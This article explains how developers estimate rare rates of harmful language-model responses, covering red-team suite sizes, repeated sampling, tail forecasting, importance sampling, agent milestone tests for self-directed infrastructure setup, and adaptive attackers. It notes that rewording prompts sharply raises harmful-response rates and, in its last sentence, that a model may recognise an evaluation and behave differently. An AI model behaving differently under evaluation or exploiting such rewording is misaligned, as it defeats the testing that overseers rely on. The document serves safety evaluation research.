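Language models have no guarantee like the one an adaptive filter gives for every query, so developers have to estimate from tests how often a model will respond harmfully.

Suppose every response is harmful with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The probability of at least one harmful response in N attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^N,

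and the expected number of harmful responses is Np. For p = 0.001, the probability is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 4,600.

If a model goes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Real tests can be about this size. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a 2025 study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 failures in a million queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use for this reason.

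To show that N queries will cause at most one failure on average, a developer needs about 3N trials without a failure. Showing that the chance of any failure in those N queries is below 5% takes about 58N such trials, or 58 million for a million queries.

### What red-team suites can show

A red-team suite is a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result on each of eight published suites would prove. Its figures come from the number of prompts in each suite and a range of assumed failure rates, not from new tests of models. The table applies the same formulas to three of the suites.

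| Prompts in the suite | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result (95%) | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench) | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a model whose failure rate is unacceptable. Keeping the probability of a false certification below 5% requires 299 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts for the 1% rate, but none has enough for the 0.1% rate.

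The probability that a model with a clean result has a failure rate of 0.1% also depends on how common such models are, so it is not the 73% in the table. Suppose a tester initially thinks that rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. After a clean result on 520 prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%. A suite that is informative about common failures can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones.

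These figures treat the prompts as independent, although many come from the same templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the measured failure rate is 1.9 times as high as it would be for independent prompts. In that case, 520 prompts give roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

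The failure probability also varies from prompt to prompt. One model might respond harmfully to any prompt with probability 0.1%, while another always responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the rest. If a tester draws prompts at random and collects one response to each, both models fail 0.1% of the time, and the tester cannot tell them apart however many prompts they draw. If the tester instead repeats one random prompt 1,000 times, the first model fails at least once with probability 63%, and the second with probability 0.1%.

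Sampling many prompts once each measures the average failure probability over a distribution of prompts, whereas repeating one prompt measures the failure probability of that prompt. The average alone can badly misstate what happens when users repeat their queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the probability vary between queries according to a beta distribution, which it fits to a small number of attempts per query. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 has an average of 1%, but most queries have a much lower probability. After 1,000 attempts at each query, about 37% of queries will have produced a failure. If every query had a failure probability of 1%, the expected share would be nearly 100%.

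In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated each of StrongREJECT's 313 queries 10,000 times on five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. With random sampling, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

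*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, comparing three responses per prompt with 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts with 100 responses. Some of this drop is automatic, because extra responses can only reveal more failures. The estimated failure rates are more informative, but they depend heavily on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful responses 1.3% of the time, but its failure rate rises to 7.8% if failures to refuse and incoherent text also count.

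Broadwater predicts the number of failures in use by multiplying such rates by the number of queries. For GPT-OSS-20B, this gives between 1,262 and 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries. The prediction applies to prompts like the 90 in the test, which were all chosen to probe safety, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer failures. Correlation between responses would not change the expected number of failures, but it would make the actual number less predictable.

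Developers who report results should say whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses for four of the prompts. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

### Forecasting the worst query

A prompt's failure probability is informative even when no failure occurs. A single response will almost certainly be harmless whether the prompt would cause a failure once in 1,000 attempts or once in a trillion, but only the higher rate is a warning sign. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict the worst query that a model will receive in use.

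They first estimate the failure probability p of each test query. If the failure is a particular output, the model's own token probabilities give p directly. Otherwise they sample many responses. They then convert p into a score s = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

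ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ as + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the one-in-10,000 query and 10⁻¹ for the one-in-100,000 query. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

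The test of the method used 100,000 generated queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, the method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but is only a rough proxy for useful instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

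The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, which is safer than being too low most of the time. Even an exact estimate of the score that one in n queries exceeds would fall below the highest score among n random queries about 63% of the time, so the forecasts were biased upward. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of this bias to the ranks the method assigns to the highest test scores.

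They also found bias in the opposite direction when they used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One cause of such errors is that the line only approximates a curve. Another is that the test may contain no examples of a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion queries in use will contain about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts are unrelated to its scores on the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can correct the error.

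Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make its risk easier to forecast. During training they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for errors in the forecast. They discard any change that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a task's risk. This training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 for the one small model in that comparison.

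This kind of forecast can be useful for deciding where to look, but it has no failure probability δ. It relies on the line continuing far beyond the data, which the test sample cannot confirm.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability of one prompt with far fewer responses. The tester samples from a modified model q that fails more often than the original model and corrects for the difference. If h(y) is 1 for a harmful response y and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average over sampled responses of

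h(y) × P(y under the original model) / P(y under q).

The expected value of this average is exactly the original model's failure probability, as long as q can produce every harmful response that the original can. Suppose that probability is 1 in 10,000, half of q's responses are harmful, and each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under q as under the original. Each harmful response then counts as 1/5,000, so the expected average is half of that, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses from q, the standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful responses.

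Real responses have different weights, so the choice of q matters. Angell and colleagues create less safe versions of the original model by altering its internal activations, then use a pilot sample to choose the version that should give the most stable estimates. With 500 to 1,000 samples per prompt, their estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 direct samples.

A prompt's wording can also greatly change the estimated risk, so testing a single wording can be a poor guide to how risky a request is. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one query to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite.

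Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if q rarely produces the kinds of failure that the original model does. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on models that write computer code, where a failure is a security flaw. In one task, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and its 95% interval was far below that rate. None of the original model's flawed programs appeared among those sampled from the modified model. An interval calculated from the sampled failures cannot account for kinds of failure that the sample lacks.

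Their own method, ALE, avoids some of these errors by extrapolating instead. It starts from two versions of a model, before and after safety training, and moves the probabilities of the next word in the opposite direction to the training. A number α measures the position along this path: −1 is the trained model, 0 is the earlier one, and higher values make failures more common. At some α the tester measures both the failure rate P(α) and the slope s of its logarithm. One batch is enough for both, because the slope equals the average, over the sampled failures, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with α. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, the rate at a lower position β is

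P(β) = P(α) × exp(−(α − β)s).

In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) at α = 4.5 were failures. With a slope of 1.5, the estimate for the trained model would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3.

ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs, whereas ALE uses about 1,000 labelled outputs and a less demanding scan that needs no labels. But its worst estimates were too low by a factor of eight and too high by a factor of five, and all the tests used short pieces of code from one family of models.

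Absolute error can be misleading when comparing such methods. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate is 1 in 10 million, the absolute error is only about 0.0001, but the estimate is 1,000 times too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that depends approximately on the ratio between the estimate and the true rate, and that can penalize underestimates more heavily.

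Neither importance sampling nor ALE gives an upper bound that holds with a stated probability. A rigorous lower bound is easier to obtain. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* searches for harmful responses to a prompt and adds up their exact probabilities under the model. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however the search works, so the bound has no failure probability δ. It can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

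For ordinary programs, it is sometimes possible to establish a rigorous upper bound below 3/n. In an example from Ray and Thakkar, a solver proves that a safety monitor can fail only when its input is at least 50, which happens in 0.57% of cases. The tester can then draw every sample from those cases. Nobody can yet prove anything similar for a large language model across broad regions of its inputs.

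### Agents that need several steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, require several steps. Testers often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state just before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what testers can conclude if the agent fails all of these tests.

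The answer depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose there are k milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability p, and the agent can make B attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start at B − k + 1 points, so by the union bound the agent completes the task with probability at most

(B − k + 1)p^k.

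If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes among all B attempts. When Bp is small, the probability of getting them is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 8.8% per milestone, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. Unequal probabilities with the same average would give a smaller product. If failures erase all progress, the bound keeps the risk of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is ten attempts, because the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with eleven.

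The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none.

These bounds still hold when the agent learns and adapts, provided that after every possible history its next attempt is no more likely to succeed than an attempt in the tests. This is a strong condition, and the tests cannot verify it. Suppose that in 8.8% of its campaigns the agent finds an approach that makes every attempt succeed, and in all others every attempt fails. Each test from a fresh start would still succeed with probability 8.8%. But the agent would complete all four milestones in four attempts with probability 8.8%, compared with 0.006% if the attempts were independent.

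The model also assumes that agents never take shortcuts that skip a milestone. Such shortcuts could make its estimates too low, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates were lower than agents' actual success rates on complete tasks.

### When the attacker adapts

If each attempt has at most probability p of causing a failure, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts, as with an adaptive filter, then the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, even against an adaptive attacker. Testing on random prompts limits only the average failure probability, so it doesn't show that this condition holds.

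An attacker has no reason to draw prompts from the test distribution. Kaur found that prompts in two red-team suites resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled real queries from ordinary users. How closely the suites resemble real attacks is unknown.

An attacker's attempts are not independent either, because each can depend on the responses to earlier ones. The value of p can rise as the attacker learns, and once a prompt works, the attacker can reuse or share it. Retries alone gave attackers an advantage against smoothed classifiers, and against a language model the attacker can also change the input each time.

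Adaptive search finds failures that random testing misses, and even a limited search can expose many more of them. For each of 100 sampled queries, Angell and colleagues took the rewrite with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 responses from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one response was harmful for 61% of these rewrites, compared with 11% of the original wordings. The rewrites were not designed as attacks, and an attacker who uses each response to guide the next attempt can search much further. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues predict the worst of n random queries, so they do not cover this case.

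Testers can instead treat a whole attack campaign as one trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not 100. The usual bounds apply if different people repeat the campaign from the beginning without sharing what they learned. If 59 such campaigns all fail, the success rate for attackers with similar skill and resources is below 5%, at 95% confidence.

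A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. Testers can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign on models they know to be unsafe, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test can recognise an evaluation and behave differently.
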